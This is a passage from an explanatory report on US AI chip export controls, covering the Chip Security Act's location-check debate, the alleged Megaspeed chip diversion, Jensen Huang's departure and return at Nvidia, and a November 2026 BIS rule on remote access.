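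Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits, and that a company with warning can move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. Rehman is a blogger who claims no legal experience, but the alleged dummy servers at Super Micro make this a serious objection.

Nvidia objects to the security risks and wants its chips to have "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law makes a similar case by comparing the proposal to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip with built-in government access, in which a researcher found a major flaw in 1994. The comparison is rather strained, because Clipper let officials read private messages, while a timed reply reveals only that a chip is within some distance. But any new code that answers outside signals could contain mistakes,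 and attackers would look for them.

The Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill's text forbids kill switches. But the clause it quotes only rules out reading the bill as *requiring* a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing limits what a chip can do outside set boundaries). A manufacturer could still add one voluntarily.

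The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has an interest in saying so, and Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

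Congress had not passed the Chip Security Act by early December 2026, and accounts conflict on how close it was. On 3 December, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed a report that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had backed a group of chip bills that members wanted to add to the annual defence bill. Senator Jim Banks said a few days later that Cotton and others had export control legislation "baked into that bill as well", according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). It isn't clear whether he meant the defence bill or a separate chip export bill that he sponsors.

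### Megaspeed and the November 2026 rule

Location checks are meant for cases like Megaspeed. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000, mostly recent Blackwell chips, would equal about 111,000 H100s in computing power. Epoch AI does not treat them all as smuggled, and its lowest estimate assumes that none were. According to *On the day Jensen Huang returned to Nvidia as CEO* (2026), the US Commerce and Justice departments began investigating Megaspeed in 2024.

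Jensen Huang left as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026 after reports of a relationship with Alice Huang, a former head of Megaspeed whom US officials suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. Business Standard's *Nvidia's board made a U-turn on Jensen Huang* (2026) describes his departure as a resignation, while other reports say the company ousted him. China denied the espionage allegations, and Global Rift's *The Man Nvidia Couldn't Let Go* (2026) reports that US officials have since told Congress they have no evidence that Beijing directed the relationship.

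Nvidia announced Huang's return on 23 November, after pressure from President Trump. The same day, the Commerce Department announced that it had put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist, citing the risk of diversion to China. Lawmakers who objected to Huang's return called on Congress to pass the Chip Security Act, according to China Money Network's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention* (2026).

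While Huang was away, BIS also acted against remote access, in which a Chinese company uses chips over the internet without importing them. BIS (2026) said its new rule would stop companies from getting around the restrictions by using data centres in third countries. BIS filed the rule on 16 November, and it took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

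BIS set the limit at a "total processing performance" of 12 million, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. This country list covers part of the alleged Super Micro route but not Taiwan.

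Remote access had generally been legal before then. BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing power over the internet did not fall under the export rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. With the new rule, BIS made claims about the legality of some earlier arrangements, and Morrison Foerster calls those claims contestable. Epoch's smuggling estimate excludes remote access.

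Under Grunewald's proposals, a reward could have tempted a Super Micro employee to report the alleged scheme, and regular location checks could have shown whether Megaspeed's missing chips were still in Malaysia. A reward would have been less useful at Megaspeed, because BIS would have had to collect a fine from a Singaporean company or prove that an American supplier had broken the rules.

Neither proposal would have done much about remote access before 19 November. A Chinese company that rented chips in Malaysia generally broke no export rule, so there was no penalty to fund a reward, and location checks would have shown the chips were where they were supposed to be. Location checks still can't show who is renting a chip. But large-scale remote access now requires a licence, and a data centre's employees often know who its customers are, so they may have a violation to report.
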